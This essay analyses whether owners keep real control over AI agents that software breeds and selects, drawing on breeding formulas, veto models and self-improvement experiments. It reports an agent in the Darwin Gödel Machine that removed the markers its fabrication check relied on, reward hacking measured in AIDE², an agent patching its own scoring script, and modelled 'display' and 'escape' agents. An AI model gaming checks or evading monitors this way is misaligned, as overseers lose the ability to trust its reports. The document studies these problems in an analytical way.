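The firm could protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping last year's agent and comparing it with today's every few months. The comparison would reveal the shorter conversations at once, though not a leak that occurs once in a million. Acting on it may be harder, because going back to last year's agent would also discard a year of bug fixes and knowledge of new products, and other software may now rely on how the current agent behaves. Rana and Singh call for lineage records and for variants that developers can revoke, but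 revoking a variant is much easier before a hundred others descend from it.

Nobody in this exchange has measured how quickly such changes build up, and the two sides disagree about what to do meanwhile. In the July rejoinder, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should prepare for the worst of them without waiting for certainty. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out the harm done by going without a technology, and gives the example of nuclear power, where caution led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Boudry allows that a version limited to irreversible catastrophes might be reasonable. Neither version gives much guidance to a firm deciding how often to review its customer-service agents, where mistakes are mostly small and more reviews mean slower improvements.

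### When the owner is an organisation

Most firms' agents obey the firm rather than any one person in it. Kulveit disagrees most sharply with Davidson on this point. Davidson pictures a few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies. In the exchange under Davidson's notes, Kulveit replies that large organisations don't work that way, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than they control it. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution's interests, which can differ from those of the people who run it.

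Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs from about the 13th century. The monarch once had a lot of say in what people paid and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he now has very little say over it. Kulveit suggests that AI aligned to the US government as a whole could leave officials in a similar position, approving the AI's decisions as a formality. AI aligned to the president personally would avoid that, but it would create a dictatorship that both the state and its citizens would fight.

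One reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly: Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. If this precedent holds, people who are losing control will notice and fight back. Davidson also asks why government leaders wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AI's goals, or why AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. These are good questions about governments, whose leaders have an enormous amount at stake. A manager who gradually loses influence over which agents are chosen has far less at stake and may not notice.

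Kulveit's point also complicates the changed-wish test. Suppose a manager prefers patient agents, but the firm pays the whole department by cases closed per hour. Replacing the manager with someone who prefers brisk agents wouldn't change the agents, but replacing the pay scheme would change them within days. So the organisation passes the test even though the manager fails it. The directors who set the pay scheme may be in the same position as the manager, since they answer to shareholders who compare the firm with its rivals. If Kulveit is right, there may be no one at any level who could choose differently and keep their job. Davidson expects that there will be such people, because he thinks power will end up with a small group who can coordinate. Both rely on a general picture of how organisations behave, and Kulveit's historical example is suggestive at best.

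Kulveit and Davidson also mean different things by solving alignment. Kulveit has a modest definition, that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and thinks people could still be disempowered if AI met it. Davidson replies that if AI were this well aligned, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Obedience is close to alignment in Kulveit's sense, but it leaves open whose wants within the organisation the agent will serve.

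### Where the two views divide

Much of the disagreement is about five questions, and the answers can vary by owner and by trait.

1. Does writing the score count as selecting? Boudry's answer is yes, which is most convincing when the owner knows what the score rewards and least convincing when the score came with the software.

2. Can the owner see the trait that is spreading? An owner can select for politeness but hardly against a very rare leak. Better tests would move more traits into view.

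3. Does the delegate add preferences of its own? If two search programs had the same instructions and candidates but consistently favoured different agents, the difference would come from the programs. An owner who used only one of them could easily mistake its preferences for their own.

4. Can the owner afford to refuse? An owner who would lose the business by turning down a faster agent has a veto in name only. One with loyal customers, or whose rivals face the same regulations, has more room to choose.

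5. How many generations pass between reviews, and can the change be undone? An owner who looks every ten generations and can return to any earlier version has lost little by delegating. After a thousand generations, with other systems built around the current agent, the same owner may discover an unwanted trait and have to keep it.

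## What formal models of selection and of veto power predict

How far a trait drifts while its owner isn't looking depends on how hard the search selects and on how closely the trait goes along with the score. Animal breeders use a short formula for the effect of selection, the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average trait value of the animals that become parents and that of the whole flock. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from what parents pass on. If a farmer breeds from sheep whose fleeces weigh 1 kg more than the flock's average, and h² is 0.4, the lambs should grow fleeces about 0.4 kg heavier than the old average. The other 0.6 kg came from good pasture or luck, which lambs don't inherit.

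Heritability is below 1 for AI agents, even though software can copy a configuration exactly, because their scores are noisy. The top scorer among 10,000 variants of the customer-service agent probably owes part of its score to lucky random choices of words, and its copies will do a little worse.

Neither Lewontin's conditions nor the equation includes an owner, and S is the same no matter who or what picked the parents. An owner can affect the result only by changing which trait counts or which candidates become parents.

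### Traits that come along with the score

Selecting for one trait usually moves others. Dairy farmers met this when they bred cows for milk, and the formula they use for it carries over to agents. If X is the selected trait and Y is some other trait, the correlated response in Y is

$$CR_Y = i \cdot h_X \cdot h_Y \cdot r \cdot \sigma_Y$$

- i is the intensity of selection: the selection differential in X, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread).
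- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- r is the correlation between the inherited parts of X and Y, from −1 to 1.
- σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

In the formula, selection shifts the inherited part of X by i·h_X of its own standard deviations. The inherited part of Y then shifts by r times as many of its own standard deviations, each of which equals h_Y·σ_Y.

Let X be the customer-service score and Y the agent's readiness to end a difficult conversation early. Suppose the search keeps roughly the best 38% of its variants, which gives i = 1, and that h_X = h_Y = 0.9 and r = 0.1. Y then shifts by 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 standard deviations per generation. This shift is hard to notice, and at a correlation of 0.1, Y accounts for only 1% of the inherited variation in the score. But if the search renews the variation each time, the shifts add up to about 4.2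 standard deviations over 52 weekly generations. After that year, the average agent is as quick to end a difficult conversation as roughly one variant in 75,000 was at the start.

The firm's own search selects more strongly than this. The best of 10,000 variants lies on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the drift would be 0.31 per night and would pass 4.2 within two weeks. Keeping a single winner also makes Y change by chance. Even with r = 0, the winner's Y is a random draw around its parent's, and after 52 generations the lineage would typically be about 6.5 standard deviations from where it began, in either direction. Keeping many parents largely avoids this random change.

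These figures are projections under strong assumptions. The formula treats r as constant, but the edits that raise the score next month may have different side effects from the ones that raise it now. In animals, selection also uses up variation faster than mutation replaces it. Search software can keep generating variants, though new ones may eventually differ little from earlier ones. If the variants hardly differ in how they end conversations, a shift of 4.2 standard deviations may amount to only a few seconds.

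### What a veto does to drift

If the manager measures how readily each agent ends conversations and refuses any agent that does so more readily than the original, the trait can't rise above its starting level, however many generations pass. On the first night, there would be about a 62% chance that the manager refuses the top scorer, in which case the software would have to offer the next-highest one.

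The rule excludes about half of the 10,000 variants, but the best of those left still scores about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 without the rule. If r were 0.9, the rule would exclude nearly all the top scorers, and the firm would lose far more in score. The firm can therefore stop weak side effects with little loss in score, but an owner is also most likely to overlook them.

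A manager who doesn't measure the trait can't stop the drift by refusing more often. If refusals are unrelated to Y, the agents that pass have the same average Y as the agents on offer. Refusing one offer in twenty at random leaves about 49 generations in the year instead of 52, which reduces the drift from 4.2 to 4.0. Being stricter about the score increases the drift, because it raises the selection intensity i and therefore the correlated response.

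Measuring the trait also does little good if the manager compares each agent only with yesterday's and not with a fixed standard.

### How quickly a population adapts

The breeder's equation takes the direction of selection as given. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model what happens when the direction changes, and when a search aims at the wrong target. Each agent in their model takes action a with probability f and otherwise action b. In every generation, only one action succeeds, the same one for all agents, and this is a with probability p. Agents that took the successful action each leave m copies, and the others leave none. For example, a could be a brisk reply and b a thorough one, with the market rewarding one style at a time.

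A large lineage grows by a factor of mf when a succeeds and m(1 − f) when b does. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

A lineage grows fastest when *f*, the share of its copies that choose *a*, equals *p*, the probability that *a* succeeds. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper with the same growth model, illustrates why. If *a* succeeds 80% of the time, an agent that always chooses *a* is most likely to succeed, but a lineage of such agents dies out the first time *b* succeeds. If a lineage sends 80% of its copies to *a* and 20% to *b*, its copies succeed only 68% of the time on average, but the lineage survives every outcome and grows fastest.

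Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f:

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\,[\log p - \log f] + (1-p)\,[\log(1-p) - \log(1-f)]$$

Regret is zero when f = p. After 100 generations, a lineage with a regret of 0.01 is about 37% as large as the best possible lineage.

Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.40 to 0.60 and compare three ways of adapting. In each, one agent in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still have the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and the better-adapted lineage simply outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result. Agent-directed evolution adds search: before learning, the lineage produces variants that each close a random part of the gap, up to half of it, and an evaluator keeps the closest.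 In 200,000 simulated histories, regret fell to a given share of its initial value after these average numbers of generations:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

Under Darwinian evolution, most of the 145 generations pass while the better-adapted lineage is still too rare to have much effect. Learning and search remove that wait because the common lineage can itself improve. Testing ten variants per generation cuts the time to reach 1% from 6.2 generations to 3.9, but testing twenty cuts it only to about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half the gap. In this model, most of the firm's speed comes from searching at all, and testing 10,000 variants instead of twenty adds little.

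The firm's nightly search is closest to agent-directed evolution. But the model has no owner with a right to refuse, and Brennan and colleagues note that the reward probabilities do not specify who judges the agents or by what criteria. The figure of 6.2 generations also depends on the generous assumption that every variant moves towards the target.

### Search guided by the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also suppose that the evaluator favours variants close to some value other than the true optimum, while success in the world still decides how many copies each lineage leaves. Their Theorem 5 has three parts:

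1. Measured against the evaluator's target, the searching lineage's regret falls exactly as fast as it would with a correct target.
2. Its true regret doesn't go to zero. It settles at the regret of the evaluator's target.
3. The population as a whole still approaches the true optimum, because the well-adapted lineage slowly outgrows the searching one. The long-run rate is twice the regret in part 2.

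Take their baseline, with a true optimum of 0.60, and give the evaluator a target of 0.55. The searching lineage's distance from that target, measured as regret, halves in less than one generation. Its true regret settles at

$$0.6\log\frac{0.60}{0.55} + 0.4\log\frac{0.40}{0.45} \approx 0.0051$$

Once the well-adapted lineage is common, the population's error therefore halves only about every 68 generations. Starting from one agent in 10,000, that lineage takes about 1,800 generations, or nearly five years of nightly replacement, to reach half the population, and the population's error hardly changes for most of that time.

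Other targets give very different times:

| Evaluator's target (true optimum 0.60) | True regret that remains | Generations to halve the population's error, in the long run | Generations until the well-adapted lineage is half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 1,700 | 44,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 68 | 1,800 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 17 | 450 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 2 | 50 |

Success in the world corrects gross errors quickly but barely corrects subtle ones, which also do less harm. With a target of 0.55, the search still removes about 94% of the regret that the change in conditions caused.

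This correction comes from differences in how many copies each lineage leaves, not from any owner, and it requires a better-adapted lineage to exist somewhere. If the customer-service firm runs only one lineage, the correction has to come from a competitor whose agents win the firm's customers.

Market success may also differ from what an owner wants. Suppose 0.55 is the manager's considered preference for somewhat more thorough replies, and 0.60 is what the market rewards. The mathematics is the same, but selection now removes the owner's preference instead of correcting an error. On this reading, the table quantifies Hendrycks's argument that competition leaves owners little choice. An owner with a mild preference could keep it for years, while one who insisted on 0.30 would lose most of the population to rivals within about 50 generations.

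The figure of 1,800 generations depends heavily on the assumption that the same action succeeds for every agent at once. Brennan and colleagues show that if agents' outcomes were independent, the best policy would be to always choose the action that succeeds more often. A lineage that stayed at 0.55 would then lose about 0.16 in growth per generation instead of 0.0051, and a rare rival that always chose action a would reach half the population in roughly 57 generations. Customers who judge their own conversations separately are closer to this case, so the 1,800-generation figure should give a firm little reassurance.

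### Penalties from an owner who misjudges

People do control copying in part of another companion paper, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. An owner there judges each agent and withholds a share π of copies from those that seem to pursue their own spread instead of serving people. The owner's judgement is wrong with probability ε. Four types of agent compete, with these growth factors:

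- Self-directed agents ignore what people want: m[1 − (1 − ε)π].
- Compliant agents really do serve people, at a cost c: m(1 − c)(1 − επ).
- Display agents only look compliant, at a cost c_D: m(1 − c_D).
- Escape agents spread through channels that the owner doesn't control, at a cost c_E: m(1 − c_E).

With c = 0.10, c_D = 0.15, c_E = 0.20 and an error rate of 10%, compliant agents grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, agents that ignore people's wishes grow faster. Above it, the owner's mistakes slow the growth of compliant agents so much that display agents grow faster. At a penalty of 0.9, the growth factors are 0.819m for compliance and 0.850m for display.

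Obedience rules out escape but doesn't raise the upper limit, because display is easier than escape and sets the limit by itself. Display needs no intention to deceive, so a configuration that is rude only where nobody tests it would count as display. Perfect accuracy removes the limit, because when ε is zero, compliant agents never suffer a penalty and beat display at any severity. Like the arithmetic of correlated response, the model implies that a manager gains more by measuring the right trait well than by refusing more often.

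Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when the penalties stop. The owner's past decisions affect which types are common at that point, but not which type grows fastest afterward. Suppose a trait reduces the number of copies made of an agent by 5% per generation and people no longer reward it. After 50 generations, the ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it will have fallen to about 8% of its starting value, since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. In the nightly search, 50 generations take about seven weeks. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts", and the 5% figure in this example is illustrative.

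### One offer and a fallback

The customer-service manager usually can't set a penalty or choose among variants, and can only accept or reject one offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models voters in this position. A committee proposes a level of public spending to local voters, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Nobody else can make a proposal, so the voters can't hold out for the budget they prefer.

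A simple version puts the options on a line. Let 0 be the manager's ideal conversation length, and suppose the fallback is yesterday's agent, which takes 4 minutes too long and so sits at 4. The manager approves any agent at least as close to 0 as the fallback, so any agent from −4 to 4 passes. If the search rewards short conversations, it can get an agent at −4 approved. That agent's conversations are 4 minutes too short, so the manager is no better off than with the fallback. If the search selects an agent at 1, that agent passes unchanged. If the search rewards conversations even longer than yesterday's, the veto blocks all the agents it selects and fully protects the manager from them.

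The outcome depends on how bad the fallback is. If the fallback is at 1, nothing beyond −1 can pass, but if it is at 10, an agent at −10 can. Romer and Rosenthal describe the fallback as a threat. The worse it is, the more the proposer gains from controlling the offer. Oregon's school districts offered a possible test, because what would happen after a "no" vote varied widely among them for reasons unconnected with their current needs. A school board could levy a certain sum without asking the voters, and that sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916.

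Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if the committee may raise *some* tax without their approval. They admit that this looks paradoxical, but it means that rejecting a budget no longer leaves voters with no service at all. An owner of AI agents might likewise gain more from a good fallback than from extra chances to refuse. A firm that keeps a well-tested older agent ready can reject a new one. If the supplier is about to withdraw the model that the old agent runs on, the manager will accept almost any replacement that works.

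In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer knows how people will vote and chooses an offer accordingly. Search software can reach the same result without that knowledge by offering its highest-scoring agent first, then the next highest after each refusal, until the manager accepts one. That agent will be the highest scorer the manager is willing to accept. If the score rewards brevity, it is the agent at −4.

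Their model covers a single vote, but the firm repeats the choice every night, and each approved agent becomes the next fallback. Even so, the lineage can't end up further from the manager's ideal on the line than it started, because once the agent is at −4, the manager still accepts only offers between −4 and 4. A trait that the manager doesn't measure has no such limit, as the drift of 4.2 standard deviations showed. The limit also fails if the manager's ideal shifts as they get used to shorter conversations, or if the old agent becomes unusable and the fallback gets worse.

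### The right to decide and control over the decision

The manager on the line can see exactly where each agent lies, but the superiors in Aghion and Tirole's (1997) *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* often lack such information. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But some projects are much worse than doing nothing, so a superior who knows little about them does best to approve what an informed subordinate recommends, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

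In their model the superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how well their aims agree. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - g_P(E)$$

where g_P(E) is what it costs her to find out. When she is informed, she imposes her own favourite. When she isn't, she approves the subordinate's and gets αB.

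For the customer-service firm, the search plays the subordinate, and α shows how well the score agrees with what the manager wants. The search always has something to offer, so e = 1. In the simplest version of the model only two projects are worth doing, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. The manager then overrules an offer only when informed *and* in disagreement with the search, so the approval rate is 1 − E(1 − α). Very different managers can have the same rate:

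| Chance that the manager is informed (E) | Chance that the search and the manager prefer the same agent (α) | Approval rate | Share of the best possible value, before the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 95% | 55% |

A manager who checks every agent thoroughly and nearly always agrees with the search approves 95% of offers. So does a manager who understands one offer in ten and would have preferred a different agent half the time. (The real manager can only refuse, while the superior in the model can substitute her own choice, so the shares in the last column are somewhat too high.)

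Aghion and Tirole list conditions that reduce a superior's real control, such as having too many subordinates, having to decide quickly, or sharing authority with other superiors. A manager who approves agents for forty departments every morning would meet at least the first two.

In these models, a superior may also gain by deliberately interfering less, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. This reason largely disappears when the subordinate is a search program, which tests its 10,000 variants just as thoroughly after a month of refusals. It may still apply to the engineers who maintain the program. Overall, an owner who delegates to software has less justification for not checking its work than one who delegates to people.

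### Vetoes that work without being used

So far a rarely used veto has looked weak. Political scientists have argued at length over whether rare use is evidence of weakness, and the best-known case concerns the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. By 1979 many people thought the FTC had escaped the control of Congress. They pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings on regulatory agencies, gave their budgets and appointments only perfunctory attention, and often knew little about what they did.

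Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, reply that the same signs, including infrequent hearings, would appear if Congress had firm control. Officials who know that Congress can cut their budget or call them to a hostile hearing will avoid provoking it. The more effective this "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to use it. Infrequent hearings therefore don't show whether Congress is in control.

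They looked instead at whether the agency's work followed the wishes of its overseers, which they measured using the ratings that a liberal pressure group, Americans for Democratic Action, gives to members of Congress. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the new Truth-in-Lending Act and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses. Weingast and Moran's *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) sets out the test more formally.

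This is close to a changed-wish test, and the change after the 1976 election was unusually sharp. Only two of the six senators on the subcommittee in 1977 had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The agency still had many cases under way that the old members had encouraged, and in 1979 the new subcommittee attacked it. Weingast and Moran interpret those hearings as new overseers reversing the old ones' policy, and deny that the agency had ever escaped congressional control.

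The evidence is good but not conclusive. Public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have pushed senators and officials in the same direction without either controlling the other. Influence may also have run both ways, since the FTC's chairman from 1977 had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee in the Senate. Weingast (1984), in *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, extends the argument to other agencies but says only that events at each "can plausibly be interpreted as involving Congress", which is weaker than saying Congress decided them. Even if the overseers were in control, they were a handful of senators whose views could differ a good deal from those of Congress as a whole.

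In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz added another reason why rare inspections needn't mean weak control. Congress can rely on citizens and interest groups to complain when an agency harms them, much as a city installs fire alarms instead of sending patrols to look for smoke. Customer complaints serve the same purpose for the customer-service firm. They work well for catching rudeness, which customers notice at once, but badly for catching a leaked address, because the customer may never find out where the leak came from.

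An anticipated veto can shape a delegated search only if something in the firm makes the search account for likely refusals. FTC officials read the newspapers and cared about next year's budget, but a program that ranks variants by the number of problems solved responds to neither. Engineers can anticipate refusals themselves, for example by setting the software to discard agents that offer refunds unasked, or the firm can include past refusals in the score. Otherwise, the program keeps offering the kinds of agents the manager has already refused, and the veto has an effect only when the manager uses it.

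In the approval formula, anticipation raises α. The engineers learn what the manager would refuse, or the score comes to reflect it, so the offers improve and the manager approves nearly all of them *because* the veto has force. Inattention lowers E and produces the same high rate. An approval rate of 95% is therefore consistent both with owners selecting their agents and with owners no longer doing so, which limits what anyone can infer from measured approval rates alone.

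The firm could distinguish between the two explanations by occasionally including in the morning offers an agent that the manager would certainly refuse if they understood it. An attentive manager with a well-aligned search will refuse nearly all of these agents. The manager who understands one offer in ten will approve about nine in ten of them.

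## Experiments in which software searches for better agents

Interactive evolutionary computation is about as close as software comes to a breeder choosing puppies. A program produces a set of variants, a person picks or rates them, and the program builds the next generation from those choices. In 1986, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an early example, a program that drew branching figures. He bred shapes that looked like insects by repeatedly choosing a figure for the program to mutate. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, reviewed about 250 papers that applied the method to pictures, melodies, hearing aids and much else.

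In SBART, a program for making abstract pictures, the user chooses favourites from 20 images and the program breeds 20 more from them. The only score is the user's taste, so the user does the selecting. Takagi calls user fatigue the biggest remaining problem and puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. Sounds and films are especially tiring to judge, because users have to compare each one with others from memory. Even if the customer-service manager could judge an agent as quickly as a picture, 10,000 variants a night would fill 500 screens of 20.

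Having users rate results on five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced their fatigue. In simulations, the lost precision did real harm only after tens or hundreds of generations, when most users would already have stopped. Many tasks need few generations because the user would be happy with any of a range of results. In one system for detecting damage in stainless steel, software did the selecting, with input from a person only at every hundredth generation.

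### Replacing the person with a model of their taste

Designers also tried to predict what the user would like. In one approach that Takagi describes, the program estimates the user's ratings of 200 candidates from their similarity to ones the user has already rated, and shows only the best ten. Narrowing 200 candidates to ten supplies 4.3 bits of selection, and the user supplies another 3.3 by picking one of the ten. In a robotics project, a person shone a light on a robot's sensors whenever it misbehaved. The software turned these corrections into rules, and the evolutionary search then continued without the person.

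Sorting candidates by predicted rating worked well in simulations but didn't significantly reduce the fatigue of real users, and a neural network meant to screen out unmusical melodies performed poorly. Takagi suggests two reasons why ratings are hard to predict. Simple measures of similarity treat all features alike, although eyebrows and mouths affect the impression a face makes far more than hair does. People also rate each candidate against the others in its generation, so the same face can get a high rating early on and a lower one later.

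The second difficulty would apply to a manager whose standards change. A model fitted to the manager's ratings in January might still select agents by the January standards in June, and nobody would notice unless the manager personally rated agents again.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system runs as follows:

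1. It starts an archive with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model stays fixed throughout.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
3. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the tests for that task, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
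4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. A high scorer therefore can't take over the whole search, and a low scorer always has some chance of descendants.

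People and software divided the decisions like this:

| Step | What people decided | What software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The model, its two tools and its instructions | Nothing |
| Choice of parent | The formula | Which agents became parents |
| Modification | That improvements should be general, and a few coding rules | What to change and how |
| Testing | The tasks and the thresholds for further testing | How each agent tackled the tasks |
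| Keeping | That an agent must still be able to edit code | Nothing beyond applying the rule |
| End of the run | The number of rounds, and not to use the agents in real work | Nothing |

Nobody approved individual changes. The software kept new agents that could still edit code, a rule that removed only about half of them in the main run. Selection depended mostly on which agents were chosen as parents and what changes were proposed.

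People set the benchmarks, which Boudry stresses, and nearly everything else that applied to the whole run, but software made almost every decision about individual agents.

### What eighty rounds produced

The agents were tested on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs in published software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot set, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had gained finer control over file editing and now made several attempts and picked the best.

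Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed. Their comparison used a subset of Polyglot, on which the starting agent scored 14%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

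The hypothetical firm's search always starts from the latest winner, so it most resembles the version that uses the top scorer as parent. That version did clearly worse than the full system. Three runs of the full system on the Polyglot subset averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. If an owner had deleted every agent that did worse than its parent, the search would not have produced that best agent. The owner could have refused to deploy those agents without affecting the search, because the archive would still have kept them as possible parents. For the same reason, an owner who wanted to end an agent's lineage would need a veto over the archive as well as over deployment.

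Some of the improvements the search found carried over to other models. When the researchers gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19% for the starting agent with the same model. But with two models other than the one used in its tests, the best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point. An owner who changes an agent's model therefore can't assume that earlier improvements will carry over.

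### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to work on a fault in the agents. When the record of a task grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result as ordinary text, without running anything. One such result was that six software tests had all passed.

To detect this, the software wrote special markers into the record whenever an agent actually used a tool. A model that was inventing tool use would tend to imitate the record, including the markers, so the software counted any marker in the model's own text as an invention. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for inventing nothing and, if it did so, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

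The researchers told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking code while the agents modified themselves, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible.

Two agents stood out in 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting descriptions of tool calls that had not taken place. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, its parent replaced the markers with a different way of recording tool use. The model could still invent results, but they no longer contained anything the checking code would detect.

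People found the problem by reading the changes. Sakana AI, which built the system with university researchers, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the archive's traceable record of every modification let the developers catch it quickly. The score could not have revealed the problem, since a real solution would also have earned 2.0. Running the search for longer wouldn't have helped either; in Lo and Zhao's model, more search only brings a lineage to the wrong target sooner.

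A manager who received only the top scorer and its score would have approved agent 114, but one who also read the few dozen altered lines and knew what the markers were for would have refused it and could have taken agent 96 instead. The right to refuse could therefore have changed which agent was chosen or made no difference, depending on what information came with the offer.

The parent broke an explicit instruction, so the episode isn't a clean example of obedient agents producing an unwanted result. But the researchers gave that instruction only because they had foreseen the danger. If they hadn't mentioned the markers, the same edit would have broken no rule and scored just as well. The edit also may not have been an attempt to cheat. The comments in the new code describe a switch to a structured format, which is a common kind of tidying among programmers.

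The experiment is also a rough changed-wish test. The researchers used the same machinery to ask first for better coding and then for less fabrication, and they got different agents, so in that sense their wishes did steer the search. For agent 114, though, the new wish affected the search only through a formula that left part of it out.

### Seven changes in eight days

In September 2026 the company Weco AI published results from AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the code of another. The agent being rewritten does research tasks, such as improving a program that trains a model. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, gave every version the same budget and graded it on data it never saw while working. The system adopted a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far, and the next rewrite started from the adopted version.

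In eight days the system proposed 99 changes and adopted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs adopted only two and four changes. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent.

The researchers then tested the agents for reward hacking, which the grade had not included. Reward hacking means raising a measured result without achieving what the measure was for. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then checked whether the gains survived when the code became part of a real training program. If a gain mostly vanished, they counted it as reward hacking. The starting agent did this in 55% of cases, the final one in 32% and the engineers' agent in 39%. The test had only 38 cases, and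 the count fell from 21 for the starting agent to 12 for the final one, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The drop in hacking was a correlated response that an owner would want. A likely reason is that hidden data decided the grade, so tricks that raised only the visible score did not improve it. Every request for code that the final agent sends to its model includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the result. The researchers can't tell which changes reduced the hacking, but their decision to grade on hidden data probably mattered a good deal. In the breeder's formula, whoever designs the score influences the correlation r as well as the trait under selection.

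The final agent also has a rule against choosing a program that got one lucky high score, and this rule too seems to have been kept without helping. When the researchers replayed earlier runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. An owner reading the code would reasonably assume it had an effect. Srikanth and colleagues say their agents are hard to interpret, and that they don't know which parts improve performance and which are leftovers.

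The final agent also patched one of its scoring scripts, which had crashed whenever a single case failed, so that the remaining cases would count. The researchers regard this as a repair, and it sounds like one. But as with the removal of the markers, an agent under selection altered the process that produced its score. A higher score doesn't show which kind of change was made, so somebody has to read the change and know what the test was meant to measure.

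Grades are also noisy, so a rewrite can score well by luck and become the starting point for all later rewrites, even if it is worse than the agent it replaced. Adopting only clear improvements would reduce that risk, but it would mean more testing or slower progress.

### Does it matter which agent runs the search?

An obedient search agent might still have preferences of its own, and AIDE² came close to testing this. Srikanth and colleagues started six searches from the same agent. The engineers' agent proposed the rewrites in three searches, and an agent that AIDE² had discovered proposed them in the other three. After 50 rounds, the average grades were 0.782 and 0.780, respectively.

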